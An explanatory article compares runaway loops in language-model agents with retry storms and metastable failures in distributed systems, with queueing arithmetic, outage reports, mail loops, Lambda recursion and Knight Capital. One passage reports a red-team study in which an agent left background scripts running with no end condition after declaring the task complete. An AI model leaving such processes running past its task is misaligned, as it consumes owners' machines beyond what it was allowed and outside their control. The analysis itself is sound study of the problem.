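# Runaway loops in language-model agents compared with retry storms in software systems

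## What an agent loop, a retry and an overload are

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results to the model. Some of these loops do not end when they should. An agent may repeat the same search without getting new information, run up charges, leave unneeded processes running, or send a web service more requests than it can handle. Engineers of distributed systems, in which programs on many computers call one another over a network, have long dealt with a similar failure called a retry storm. In a retry storm, an overload makes requests fail, and clients prolong the overload by sending those requests again. Retry storms are a type of metastable failure, which is a failure that persists after its trigger is gone.

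A runaway agent loop and a retry storm can look identical in a log, because both can appear as the same request repeated many times. Software engineers already have remedies for retry storms, such as waiting longer between attempts and limiting their number. Whether those remedies also help with an agent depends on why the agent repeats itself, which in turn depends on how an agent run and an ordinary network request work.

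### One agent run, step by step

A language model only produces text. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers using Claude, the model "never runs anything on its own". It produces a structured request, called a tool call, for a single action such as a search, a shell command or a request to a web service. A program outside the model performs the action and sends back the result.

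Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a short run. A user types an instruction to fix the failing tests in a file of code. The program sends the model this instruction, along with some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call to run the tests. The program runs them, finds three failures, and adds that output to the text. In the second step, the model receives all the text so far, including its own earlier tool call, and replies with calls to read the code file and the test file. In the third, it calls tools to make an edit and run the tests again, and all three tests pass. The fourth reply is a sentence of plain text reporting the fix. The program stops because this reply contains no tool call.

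OpenAI's *Running agents*, which documents the company's toolkit for building agents, describes the same rule, treating a reply as final when it has text of the desired type and no tool calls. In code, the agent is a "while" loop whose condition depends on the model's latest output. A loop over a list of a hundred files always ends after the hundredth file, but an agent loop ends only when the model produces a final reply, and nothing in the loop itself guarantees that it will.

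Developers can guarantee that the loop ends by adding a stopping bound, a limit that applies whatever the model outputs. Anthropic's toolkit accepts a maximum number of tool-using steps and a maximum spend in dollars, but sets neither by default. A limit of two steps would have halted the example above before the edit. OpenAI's toolkit raises an error once a run exceeds its maximum number of steps. (Both companies count these steps as "turns", though OpenAI's engineers also use "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final reply.) For tools such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers and caps the iterations. When the loop reaches the cap, the server returns a reply marked as paused, which the client program can send back to continue. If the client always sends it back, the cap interrupts the loop but doesn't end it.

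Models read and write text in tokens, each often a word or part of one, and providers usually charge by the token. The text that the program sends at each step is the context, and it grows as the run goes on, because every tool call and every result joins it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sends the whole history again with each request, so that the total amount sent over a conversation grows quadratically. The arithmetic is simple. If the opening text has *p* tokens and each step adds *d* more, then *n* steps send

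*np* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in all. With 5,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 added per step, ten steps send 95,000 tokens and a hundred steps send 5.45 million. Ten times as many steps mean some fifty-seven times as much text. Providers soften this with prompt caching, which reuses the computation for any part of the text that exactly matches the beginning of an earlier request. With cache hits, Bolin notes, the work of running the model grows linearly instead.

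Every model also has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens for one call, counting both input and output. In current agents, this limit often doesn't stop a runaway loop. When the context approaches the limit, both Codex and Anthropic's toolkit automatically replace the older history with a shorter version and continue. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive the summary. Summarizing is meant to let long tasks finish, but it also removes an incidental limit on runaway loops and may drop information the model needs to finish.

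### One request to a busy server

Each call to a model over the network, and each tool call that reaches an outside service, is also an ordinary request from a client to a server. The server has a fixed number of workers, and if all are busy, the request joins a queue. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's guidance on keeping large services running, gives an example of the resulting delay. If a worker needs 100 milliseconds per request and the queue holds ten requests for every worker, a request that arrives when the queue is nearly full takes 1.1 seconds, including one second of waiting.

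A queue can absorb a short burst of requests but not a lasting excess. If a server can finish 10,000 requests a second but receives 10,100 and queues the rest, the queue grows by 100 requests every second. After 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, 100,000 requests are waiting and a new one takes ten seconds to reach a worker, even though the load is only one percent above capacity.

A client uses memory and connections while it waits for an answer, so engineers set a timeout, which is the longest it will wait. A long timeout lets stalled requests pile up, while a short one cuts off requests that were about to succeed. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, describes how Amazon's engineers choose an acceptable share of healthy requests to cut off, such as 0.1 percent, and set the timeout to the response time that this share has exceeded in the past.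 When a server is overloaded, requests can exceed even a carefully chosen timeout. In Google's example, the client allows ten seconds but the request spends eleven in the queue. If the server then processes the request anyway, it does the full work after the client has stopped waiting.

After a timeout or an error, the client can retry by sending the request again. This is usually sensible. According to the Amazon Builders' Library, large services seldom fail as a whole; more often, a small share of requests fails, or all requests fail briefly. If one request in a hundred fails, independently of the others, one retry cuts the failures that a user notices to one in 10,000, and a second cuts them to one in a million. Together, the retries add only about one percent more traffic. Retrying a request that changes something is riskier, because the server may have carried out the request despite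 the timeout. Repeating a request to create a virtual machine, for example, may create two. Engineers avoid this by making such requests idempotent, so that the effect occurs once however often the request arrives.

The calculation assumes that requests fail independently and that the fault passes soon. Neither is true in an overload, because the requests fail for a common reason and each retry adds to the load. Google gives the example of a server that rejects everything above 10,000 requests a second instead of queueing it. If 10,100 requests arrive, it rejects 100. Those 100 come back a second later on top of the next 10,100, so the server receives 10,200 and rejects 200. The next second brings 200 retries, and the one after that brings 300. Retries that add one percent to the load in normal conditions therefore add more each second during an overload, and fewer and fewer requests succeed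 at the first attempt.

In an agent, either the software beneath the model or the model itself can retry a failed request. OpenAI's toolkit, for example, automatically repeats requests that fail because a conversation is locked, pausing between attempts, without involving the model. When a tool call fails, the error message enters the model's context as text, and the model may then repeat the call, change it, or report that the task cannot go on. Anthropic says that after a refused call, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A limit on the software's retries does not limit the model's, and the two multiply. If the software tries three times per call and the model makes the call four times, the server receives twelve requests.

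### Four failures that get run together

People use the phrase "runaway agent" for failures that exhaust different resources at different people's expense.

| Failure | What runs out | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| One agent repeats a step | The run's time, its remaining steps and its context window | The user who is waiting for the result |
| Charges accumulate | Money or prepaid credit | Whoever pays for the model and the tools |
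| Processes or agents multiply | Memory, processor time and process slots on a machine | The machine's owner and the other programs on it |
| A shared service is overloaded | The service's workers, memory and queue, or a rate limit that several clients share | All clients of the service, including those that behaved normally |

A rate limit, in the last row, is a ceiling on requests or tokens per unit of time.

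These failures share a name because one often causes another, but they also occur alone. Excess charges are the easiest to separate from the rest. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a proposal for defending agents against attacks on their resources, points out that an attacker can drive up an agent's token use without necessarily preventing it from completing the task. The user then gets the answer, and the only harm is a larger bill. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications, distinguishes "denial of wallet", which burdens whoever pays for the model by use, from denial of service, which shuts out legitimate users. OWASP is describing attacks, but accidents divide the losses in the same way.

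In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) come nearest to counting how often the failures coincide. They wrote a program that searches the source code of agents for loops without an effective stopping bound. In 6,549 code repositories they confirmed 68 such loops, spread over 47 projects, and noted what each could exhaust. For 65 it was the budget for model calls, for 65 the capacity of the model service, for 19 the context window, and for 5 the rate limit of an outside tool. Some loops could exhaust more than one of these. The researchers judged from the code what a loop could use up if it ran away, and did not observe it happening. The figure for service capacity may be unreliable, because it equals the figure for the call budget, down to the number of projects affected (44). This suggests that both labels follow from one property, an unlimited path to a model call.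 A runaway loop of that kind will certainly cost money, but reading the code can't establish whether one agent, making one call after another, would noticeably burden a large provider.

With multiplying processes, unlike the rest, the agent may already have finished. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies in which researchers tried to make agents misbehave, includes a test meant to trap agents in endless loops. Instead of looping, one agent, Ash, wrote two background scripts, a monitor and an updater, declared "Setup Complete!" and left both running with no condition under which they would end. Another agent task, relaying messages, produced a scheduled job with no end date. A limit on the agent's steps would not have stopped Ash's scripts, because they ran in the operating system, outside the agent loop. Such a script need not call a model, so it can occupy a machine indefinitely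 without adding to the token bill. In another case from the study, which did use tokens, two agents kept answering each other's messages until their owner panicked and took one of them down.

The overloaded service is the only one of the four whose victims may have no connection with the agent. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in software that serves models from several providers, describes agents that all get an error during a provider's outage and retry at the same fixed interval. Its simulation has 100 simultaneous clients calling a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. If each client retried once a second, they would send 6,000 requests a minute, 400 times the limit. The retries repeatedly use up the allowance, and according to *FailureAtlas* they also generate charges for partly completed replies. The overload thus costs money, although no agent here is stuck in its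 reasoning and each retries as a naive network client would.

*What is Backoff For?* (Brooker, 2022) distinguishes overload caused by too many first tries, where clients send too much new work, from overload caused by too many second tries, where they resend the same work. Second tries sustain a retry storm, and clients send them because earlier tries failed. Enough extra capacity would end the storm, because the requests would succeed and clients would have nothing left to retry. With the same extra capacity, an agent that keeps repeating a search that has already succeeded would repeat it faster.

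Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, also asks whether a client waits for one request to finish before it sends the next. An agent that makes its tool calls in sequence does wait, so a slow service slows the agent down. Programs that start a new process for every call don't slow down in this way, and neither does a large group of agents that start work independently. Repetition that is harmless in one agent may therefore overload a service when many agents do it, even if every request is a first try. In a retry storm, failed requests add load, and the added load makes more requests fail. Which of the four failures share this cause, and which only produce the same log lines?

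## How a retry storm keeps a service down after its cause has gone

The overloaded service is the only one of the four failures with a worked-out theory. Bronson and colleagues (2021) gave the theory its present form in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, which identified one pattern behind failures that had looked unrelated over years of operating large systems. Engineers already had several names for it, including persistent congestion, death spiral and retry storm. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, Brooker (2021) called the paper important but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering and operations research knew such behaviour well. He did not dispute its main point, that the root cause of a metastable failure is the feedback loop and not the trigger. If engineers repair only the trigger, the loop remains and another trigger can start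 it again.

### From a healthy service to a stuck one

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) describe the failure by comparing the work that arrives each second with the work the service can do in that time. In an example from the slides of their talk, a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Another program on the same machines then uses so much processor time that the service's capacity drops to 600. Requests fail, clients send them again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the other program finishes, capacity returns to 1,000, but the service stays overloaded because 1,400 requests a second are still arriving, even though demand from users is still only 700.

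A service is in a stable state when its load is low enough that it recovers by itself from any temporary overload. At 700 requests a second, this service was in a vulnerable state. It worked normally and would have kept doing so without a disturbance, called a trigger. A trigger can add load, as when a celebrity posts a baby picture, or remove capacity, as when a rack of machines fails. A trigger smaller than the spare capacity, here 300 requests a second, does no lasting harm.

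A larger trigger overloads the service, but the overload is not yet a metastable failure. Charapko (2024), one of Huang's co-authors, shows it as a separate stage. If engineers remove the trigger during this stage, the load falls below capacity and the backlog clears. The failure becomes metastable when a sustaining effect, such as the retries, has grown so much that removing the trigger would no longer bring the load below capacity.

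Huang and colleagues prove that this cannot happen below a certain load:

stable threshold = normal capacity ÷ maximum amplification

The amplification is how much the feedback loop can multiply the work, reduce the capacity, or both. One retry per request can double the work, so the service in the example, which can handle 1,000 requests a second, has a threshold of 500. Two retries can triple the work, which lowers the threshold to 333. If clients retry without limit, no load is safe. Operators can end the failure by pushing the load below the threshold, usually by refusing requests (load shedding), or by raising the threshold, either by adding capacity or by allowing fewer retries. Cutting the users' own requests from 700 to 600 a second might not be enough, because 600 requests with one retry each make 1,200, which still exceeds the service's capacity.

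Few operators keep their systems below the threshold, because the unused capacity is expensive. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache that answers nine requests in ten lets the system handle 3,000, but if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Brooker adds that retries lower the everyday error rate, so a team that reviews this rate every week will conclude that more retries make the service better, even though they also make a small outage more likely to become a large one.

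### The queue that does not drain

The server in *Addressing Cascading Failures* rejected its excess requests. A server that queues them can be even harder to recover, because it also spends time on requests that nobody is waiting for. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes close to the smallest system that behaves this way. One server can process an average of 10 requests a second, and clients send an average of 9.5 new ones. If a client gets no answer within 9 seconds, it tries again, up to three times, so one request can become four attempts. Arrivals and processing times vary randomly around their averages. The standard formula for this kind of queue gives an average of about 19 requests in the system, each answered in about two seconds, well within the timeout.

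In the simulation, new requests jump to 20 a second for 200 seconds. The server falls behind by ten requests every second, so within about ten seconds 100 requests are waiting. A request that joins the queue behind them waits ten seconds, but its client gives up after nine and sends a second attempt, which goes to the back of the same queue. Nothing removes the first attempt, so the server still processes it and returns an answer that the client no longer accepts. The second attempt also expires before the server reaches it.

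Retries now arrive alongside the new requests. In any one second, the server receives 9.5 first attempts, 9.5 second attempts from clients that started 9 seconds earlier, 9.5 third attempts from 18 seconds earlier, and 9.5 fourth attempts from 27 seconds earlier. That makes up to 38 requests a second for a server that can finish 10. The queue stays full after the spike ends because the ordinary 9.5 requests a second are enough to produce the other 28.5. In the simulation, the queue had still not emptied 600 seconds after the load returned to normal. The server was in a state Brooker describes as "Up, but down." It was working at full capacity, but its goodput, the rate of useful completed work, was close to zero.

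The exact turning point is less certain than the mechanism. Dividing the queue length by the server's speed suggests that requests usually time out once 90 are waiting. Alvaro and colleagues put the turning point at about 100 in one passage and at about 65 or 75 in others. It is hard to determine partly because the outcome also depends on how many clients are about to retry. A queue that would drain when few retries are pending may grow when many are.

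Without retries, the same queue drains. If 100 requests are waiting when the spike ends, the server finishes 10 a second while 9.5 arrive, so the queue shrinks by one request every two seconds. After about 20 seconds it is down to 90, and new requests begin to succeed. After about three minutes it is back to its usual length. Only users who arrived while the queue was too long get an error. A simple queue like this either keeps up with its arrivals or falls behind permanently, and is never metastable. Alvaro and colleagues think this partly explains why mathematicians who study queues had given metastability so little attention.

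The example gives a condition for vulnerability. Let *λ* be the rate of new requests, *μ* the rate at which the server can finish them, and *a* the largest number of attempts per request. The system is vulnerable if

*λ* < *μ* < *aλ*

The left half means the server can carry its normal load, and the right half means it cannot if every request uses all its attempts. Here, 9.5 < 10 < 38. To stay below the stable threshold, the server could take at most 2.5 new requests a second, which would leave three quarters of its capacity idle.

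Meeting the condition makes the failure possible but not inevitable. When Alvaro and colleagues throttled new requests to 8 a second, the simulated queue emptied quickly, even though four attempts at each of those requests would still come to 32 a second. The length of the queue also matters. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues simulate a server that can finish 10 requests a second and normally receives 5, with a timeout of 5 seconds and five retries. They raise the load to 15 for ten minutes and then return it to 5. If the queue can hold 150 requests, the server is still failing half an hour later, even though new requests are arriving at half the rate it can nominally handle. If the queue can hold only 35, the server recovers, because a request at the back waits about 3.5 seconds and every accepted request is answered in time. At the back of a queue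 of 150, the wait is 15 seconds, three times the timeout, so a longer queue meant as a precaution against bursts can let the failure persist.

The researchers then ran the long-queue version on Amazon's real infrastructure, using a dummy service that slept instead of doing work. It got stuck as predicted, but the share of traffic made up of retries was about 20 percent higher than in the simulation, and they had not yet explained why.

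### Retry storms on a real database and in outage reports

Huang and colleagues produced a retry storm on MongoDB, a widely used database, running on three machines. Clients completed about 6,200 operations a second, waited up to 3 seconds for each one, and retried up to four times. The researchers triggered the storm by temporarily cutting the main machine's processor time.

| Cut in processor time | Duration | Operations per second before the cut | Outcome |
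|---|---|---|---|
| 78 percent | 10 seconds | about 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80 percent | 10 seconds | about 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80 percent | 9 seconds | about 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80 percent | 10 seconds | about 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that did not recover, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while completed operations fell by about 90 percent, to 600. The researchers watched for 500 seconds and saw no improvement. They report one result for each setting, so the boundary may not lie exactly between nine and ten seconds. Still, an engineer watching this database would have had very little warning, because failures and retries did not rise more in this run than in the others until the last second of the trigger.

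To find out how often such failures occur, the same researchers read public outage reports from cloud providers and smaller companies, more than 600 of them according to the slides. The paper's table lists 21 metastable failures, while its abstract counts 22. The extra one is probably an incident at Twitter, where two of the authors worked, which the paper describes from internal data. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. The text names eleven of these, and the table marks a twelfth, a nine-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2021. A planned expansion at AWS overloaded an internal network, connections timed out, and the retries added load that caused more timeouts.

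These outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and the longest, at IBM, lasted over three days. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs accounted for about 45 percent of the triggers, and load spikes for about 35 percent. In more than half of the cases, engineers restored service by directly reducing the load, for example by throttling or dropping requests. The researchers attribute at least four of the fifteen major AWS outages of the preceding decade to metastable failures.

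The survey's 21 cases in 600 reports, about 3.5 percent, can't be used to estimate how common the failure is, because companies publish reports mainly about serious outages and many reports omit the details that would identify a feedback loop. The researchers also relied on their own judgment, and marked several of the 21 as only plausible. The survey is better evidence about what sustains the known cases than about how many there are.

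### How overload spreads

The examples so far have a single overloaded server, but large services run on many, and the arrangements that protect users from the loss of one server also pass its load to the rest. In an example from Google, two clusters of servers share the traffic, and the first handles 1,000 requests a second. When the second fails, the first receives 1,200 requests a second, which is more than it can handle. Its servers run out of memory, miss deadlines or crash, and its rate of successful answers falls well below 1,000 a second. The load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, then sends the traffic to other clusters and overloads those. The whole service can fail within a couple of minutes.

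An overloaded server can drop out of service without crashing. Load balancers regularly check whether each server responds, and an overloaded server may respond too late. The load balancer then stops sending it requests, even though it was still handling some, and the remaining servers receive its share of the traffic.

Once servers are crashing, returning to the old load is not enough to restore the service. Suppose it ran well at 10,000 requests a second and began to crash at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because each restarted server immediately receives the full traffic and crashes again. If only a tenth of the servers are up, they can handle about 1,000 requests a second, so operators have to turn away most users before they can serve any reliably. Restarted servers may also be slower at first because their caches are empty.

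A failing service can also cause the programs that call it to fail. In another of Google's examples, a group of front-end servers has 1,000 workers and receives 1,000 requests a second. Each request takes a tenth of a second, so 100 workers are usually busy. Then a fault in the underlying storage leaves 5 percent of requests unanswered, and the front end waits 100 seconds before abandoning each one. Those 50 requests a second would occupy 5,000 workers, five times as many as the front end has. As a result, about 80 percent of all requests fail, and most of those didn't need the faulty part of the storage.

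Retries multiply in the opposite direction, from the user down to the lowest service. If a request passes through *k* layers of software and each layer makes up to *a* attempts, the lowest service can receive

*a*<sup>*k*</sup>

attempts for one action by one user. Google describes a database beneath three layers, namely a back end, a front end and the code in the user's browser. If each makes three retries, and therefore four attempts, the database can receive 4³ = 64. With a fourth such layer, the figure would be 256. Where the layers have different limits, the total is the product of those limits. The lowest service receives this maximum only when every attempt fails, which is just what happens when it is overloaded.

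Layering therefore makes a service much more vulnerable than you would expect from any single retry setting. In the condition above, *a* becomes *a*<sup>*k*</sup>, and the load at which the database is certain to recover falls to 1/64 of its capacity, or about 1.6 percent. No one runs a database at so low a load, so Google advises against retrying at several layers. In an agent, the model adds another layer when it repeats a failed tool call.

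A large outage at Google Cloud on 12 June 2025 had a related cause, although clients' retries were not the main problem. It began in Service Control, a system that checks customers' requests against policies and quotas. According to Google's incident report, quoted on the blog of software developer Willison (2025), someone inserted a policy change with blank fields at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time. The database copied the change around the world within seconds. The blank fields triggered new code in Service Control that had never run during its rollout, and Service Control's programs crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), an outside account, describes the same sequence.

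When Service Control restarted in the largest regions, many of its programs started at the same time and overloaded the database table they all depended on. According to Google's report, reproduced on the status page of Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, Service Control lacked randomized exponential backoff, which would have spread the attempts out. Engineers limited how quickly new programs could start and moved some of the traffic to other databases. Full recovery in the us-central1 region took up to about two hours and forty minutes.

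This was a second overload with a different mechanism from the bug that started the outage, and the engineers ended it by reducing load, as in most of the cases that Huang and colleagues collected. It was metastable only if it caused further restarts or repeated reads that kept the table overloaded, rather than passing after one burst of restarts. Google's remark about backoff suggests that something was repeating, but the report doesn't establish that the table would have stayed overloaded if the engineers hadn't intervened. The AWS outage of 2021 is a clearer example of a retry storm, because timeouts caused retries, which caused more timeouts.

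### The dispute over what counts as metastable

Retry storms dominate the literature on metastability, and some researchers think this has narrowed the idea too much. In *Modeling Metastability*, Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025) write that load spikes, capacity drops and retry storms are "at most a small part" of the metastable behaviour they have met while operating a very large system. Their definition doesn't mention overload. It compares two copies of a system, one fresh and one that has just been through a disturbance, that receive the same input from then on. If their outputs keep differing for ever, the disturbed copy is in a metastable state. The state is strongly metastable if no finite sequence of later inputs can undo it.

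A retry storm fits this definition easily. In their simplest model, a server handles three requests per round and its queue holds ten. Once more than four are waiting, clients begin to resend, up to three requests per round. A burst of eight requests causes some resending and then clears. After a burst of ten, the server completes three requests in every round and three repeats take their place, even if no user ever sends anything again. (Clients in this model never give up. With a limit on retries, the queue would eventually empty once new requests stopped.)

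Other systems fit the definition without being overloaded. After a single large input, one of the paper's models permanently adds a spike to its output in every second round. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report seeing such oscillations in their own data centres. They also prove that a metastable state requires a feedback loop, but that a loop alone is not enough. An ordinary queue has a feedback loop, because its length in each round depends on its length in the previous round, but it still drains.

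Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, go further and argue that overload is a symptom, caused by components that each restore order alone but disturb one another when combined. In a retry storm, the client resends requests to clear its list of unanswered ones, which lengthens the server's queue. The server works through that queue in order, repeats included, which delays the answers that would shorten the client's list. The failure therefore depends on which work the server does first. In their model, the server can handle 35 requests per step and receives 30 new ones, and after a large enough surge it never recovers. If the server keeps new requests and retries in separate queues and takes the new ones first, the failure can disappear, even though clients retry as often as before. Backoff also removes the failure, but it makes waits longer.

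That result is a fair objection to calling retries the whole cause, because changing only the order in which the server handles requests changes the outcome. It is less clear how many real systems could use this remedy, since the server must be able to tell a retry from a new request.

The broader claim, that retry storms are a small part of the whole, has weaker support because it rests on the researchers' experience with systems that outsiders cannot inspect. Their main new case, a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept oscillating, comes from an internal report. However, Huang and colleagues' survey can't refute the claim. Huang and colleagues searched public reports for amplified work and for the measures that engineers take against overload, so they would probably have missed an oscillation that caused neither.

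The two camps are also closer than the wording suggests, because both require a feedback loop that outlasts its trigger. They differ over whether the loop has to produce an overload. Huang and colleagues did not limit metastability to retries. At Twitter, they found a loop in which a long queue filled the memory, the program spent more time freeing unused memory, requests took longer, and the queue grew. The success rate kept falling even after engineers cut the load to more than 20 percent below an earlier, healthy level. Shedding enough load eventually stopped the fall, but the rate stayed below the service's target until engineers restarted the service.

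The definitions also differ on duration. The 2025 definition requires a difference that lasts forever, while Alvaro and colleagues treat a metastable state as one the system will eventually leave, but only after far longer than its normal operations take. Huang and colleagues counted a cache as failed if it didn't recover within an hour, although they expected it to refill eventually. This distinction makes no practical difference to an operator whose service has been down since the morning.

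The choice of definition matters more for agents. If a metastable failure has to be an overload, an agent that keeps repeating a search isn't having one when the service answers promptly, because the repeats don't make any request fail. Under the broader definition it might be, if a passing event started the repetition and the agent's own earlier output keeps it going. A missing stopping bound wouldn't be enough to show this. One would have to remove whatever started the loop, leave the rest of the context in place, and see whether the agent keeps repeating the search.

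## Other loops in ordinary software that do not stop by themselves

Ordinary programs can also repeat an action indefinitely, even when every service they call answers promptly. This happens when the signal that the work is finished never reaches them or arrives too late. Adding servers doesn't help, because the existing ones have enough capacity. Engineers have seen such loops in email, cloud computing, stock trading and autoscaling.

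### Mail that answers mail

If Ann and Ben both switch on automatic out-of-office replies and Ann sends Ben one last message before she leaves, Ben's responder answers Ann, Ann's responder answers that reply, and the exchange continues until someone intervenes. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), an internet standard for programs that reply to mail, describes this loop. Each program works as its designer intended, but the messages it receives don't indicate that another program sent them.

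The loop uses up mail server capacity and mailbox space at a steady rate, because each message triggers one reply. Moore also warns of a version that grows, known as "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which each message triggers several more. If every message triggered three more, the tenth round would contain 3¹⁰ = 59,049 messages. Moore therefore recommends that a responder write to at most one address for each message it receives.

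The standard supplies the missing signal with a line in the message header, "Auto-Submitted". Responders should add this line to their replies and should not answer a message that has it, unless its value is "no". This works only if one program adds the line and the other checks for it. If Ben's responder does neither, it answers Ann's automatic replies despite the line and leaves the line out of its own, so Ann's responder treats them as mail from a person.

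Two other rules in the standard can end the loop even then. Ann's responder may send its replies with an empty return address, which leaves Ben's with nowhere to send an answer unless it replies to the "From" address instead. Out-of-office responders should also keep a list of the people they have answered and wait several days, seven by default, before sending them the same reply again. Even if only one of the two responders keeps such a list, the exchange stops after two or three automatic messages.

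Mail servers can loop when they report failed deliveries. A server that cannot deliver a message sends a notice to the return address, and if that notice is also undeliverable, it could trigger another. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), the standard for passing mail between servers, prevents this by requiring every such notice to have an empty return address and forbidding servers to send a notice about a message that has one.

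Another loop arises when two servers are each set to forward the same person's mail to the other. Every server that handles a message adds a "Received" line to the message's header, so a server can count those lines and reject a message that has too many. Klensin calls this method effective, "although rarely optimal", and recommends a limit of at least 100 lines. Debian's *loop*, a mail-server plugin, uses the same method, which its author calls "a kluge".

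The limit has to be high because some legitimate routes are long. According to O'Reilly's *Sendmail, 3rd Edition*, a manual for a widely used mail server, sendmail allowed 25 hops by default, but 50 or more was a better setting. In Exim-users' *suspected mail loop* (2023), a mailing-list thread, an administrator traced a suspicious message from IBM and found that it really had passed through 29 servers, so sendmail's default would have returned it as a loop.

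A hop count doesn't stop Ann's and Ben's responders, because each reply is a new message whose count starts again. To stop a loop, the count has to carry over from one pass to the next. Two agents that keep answering each other, like the pair in *Agents of Chaos*, also produce a new message each time.

### Cloud functions that trigger themselves

AWS Lambda runs a piece of a customer's code, called a function, whenever a certain event occurs. *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions* (Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande) gives the example of a shop where new orders arrive as messages in one queue. A function processes each order and writes the result to a second queue. Someone then mistakenly configures the function to write to the first queue instead, so the function processes each result as a new order and writes another result to the same queue, which starts it again.

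Nothing in the message distinguishes a result from a new order, so the function treats each result as a new order and runs again. The customer pays for the extra runs. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, such a loop can also use up all the concurrency in the customer's account, the number of functions that can run at once.

AWS (2023) introduced a remedy that works much like a hop count. Each event carries a short label for the function and a count of how many times the event has already triggered it. When the function sends a message on, AWS's software library adds one to the count. After about 16 runs in one chain, Lambda automatically blocks the next one and emails the customer, though the email can take up to three and a half hours to arrive.

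Lambda does not count retries as recursion. When it blocks a run, the queue makes the message available again, as it would after any failed delivery, and Lambda blocks that attempt too. Once the message exceeds the queue's delivery limit, the queue moves it to a "dead-letter" queue, if the customer has set one up, where engineers can inspect it. Separate counters therefore stop the recursion and the retries, even though both failures look like the same function starting over and over.

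The limit applies to each chain, not to the function as a whole, so if a thousand misdirected orders arrive, the function may run about 16,000 times before Lambda has stopped every chain. If a function writes two messages on each run, and each message carries its own count, as the design implies, a single order could cause 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 runs before every branch reached the limit. AWS advises customers to set the function's concurrency to zero while they repair it, which stops all of its runs.

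The detection also works only if every service in the loop passes the count along. Puthran and colleagues list only two messaging services and direct calls between functions as covered at launch. AWS has since added file storage and another messaging service and extended the detection to all its commercial regions (AWS, 2026), but it still doesn't catch loops that pass through the DynamoDB database. For those loops, AWS recommends alarms on usage and spending, which notify the customer but don't stop the loop. Customers who use recursion on purpose can turn the detection off, because a count alone can't distinguish a deliberate loop from an accidental one.

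### Knight Capital's order router

On 1 August 2012 an order router at Knight Capital, a large US share broker, went on trading for 45 minutes on behalf of customers whose orders it had already filled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, traces the fault to an old function called Power Peg. The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Power Peg did this while counting the shares traded, and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counting to an earlier point in the program, which removed Power Peg's stopping condition, but they did not retest the function and did not notice.

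In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the software to only seven of the eight servers. When orders with the flag reached the eighth server, it ran Power Peg, which kept sending small orders regardless of how many had already gone through.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 per second. (The 4 million are described as orders in the SEC's press release, but as executed trades in its legal order.) Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million for every minute the router ran.

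Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router. The router kept sending orders even as earlier ones succeeded. This consumed Knight's capital but did not cause the exchanges to fail.

Knight had several controls that could have revealed the problem but not stopped it. The account where the unexplained shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't linked to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, raised no automatic alarms and fell behind at high volumes. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff did not act on them. During the incident, engineers removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which exposed the old code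 there too and made the problem worse.

The SEC's order does not record how Knight stopped the router, but it does identify the controls that were missing. Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have restored the missing signal. It could also have blocked new orders automatically once the firm's total exposure passed a set limit, which would have worked without that signal. Knight already had this kind of automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies. In 2011, after another system mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight changed that system to stop quoting prices after its first trade but did not look for the same weakness elsewhere.

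### Corrections that arrive too late

Some programs do receive the signal to stop, but after a delay. An autoscaler, which adds servers when load rises and removes them when it falls, is a common example. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the manual for the autoscaler in a popular system for running programs on many machines, gives the rule:

new number of servers = current number × (measured load per server ÷ target load per server)

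The autoscaler rounds the result up and, by default, repeats the calculation every 15 seconds. Suppose the target is 100 requests a second per server, ten servers are running, and traffic has just risen to 2,000 requests a second. Each server receives 200, twice the target, so the autoscaler raises the number of servers to 20. If the next measurement is current, it shows 100 requests a second per server, and the number stays at 20.

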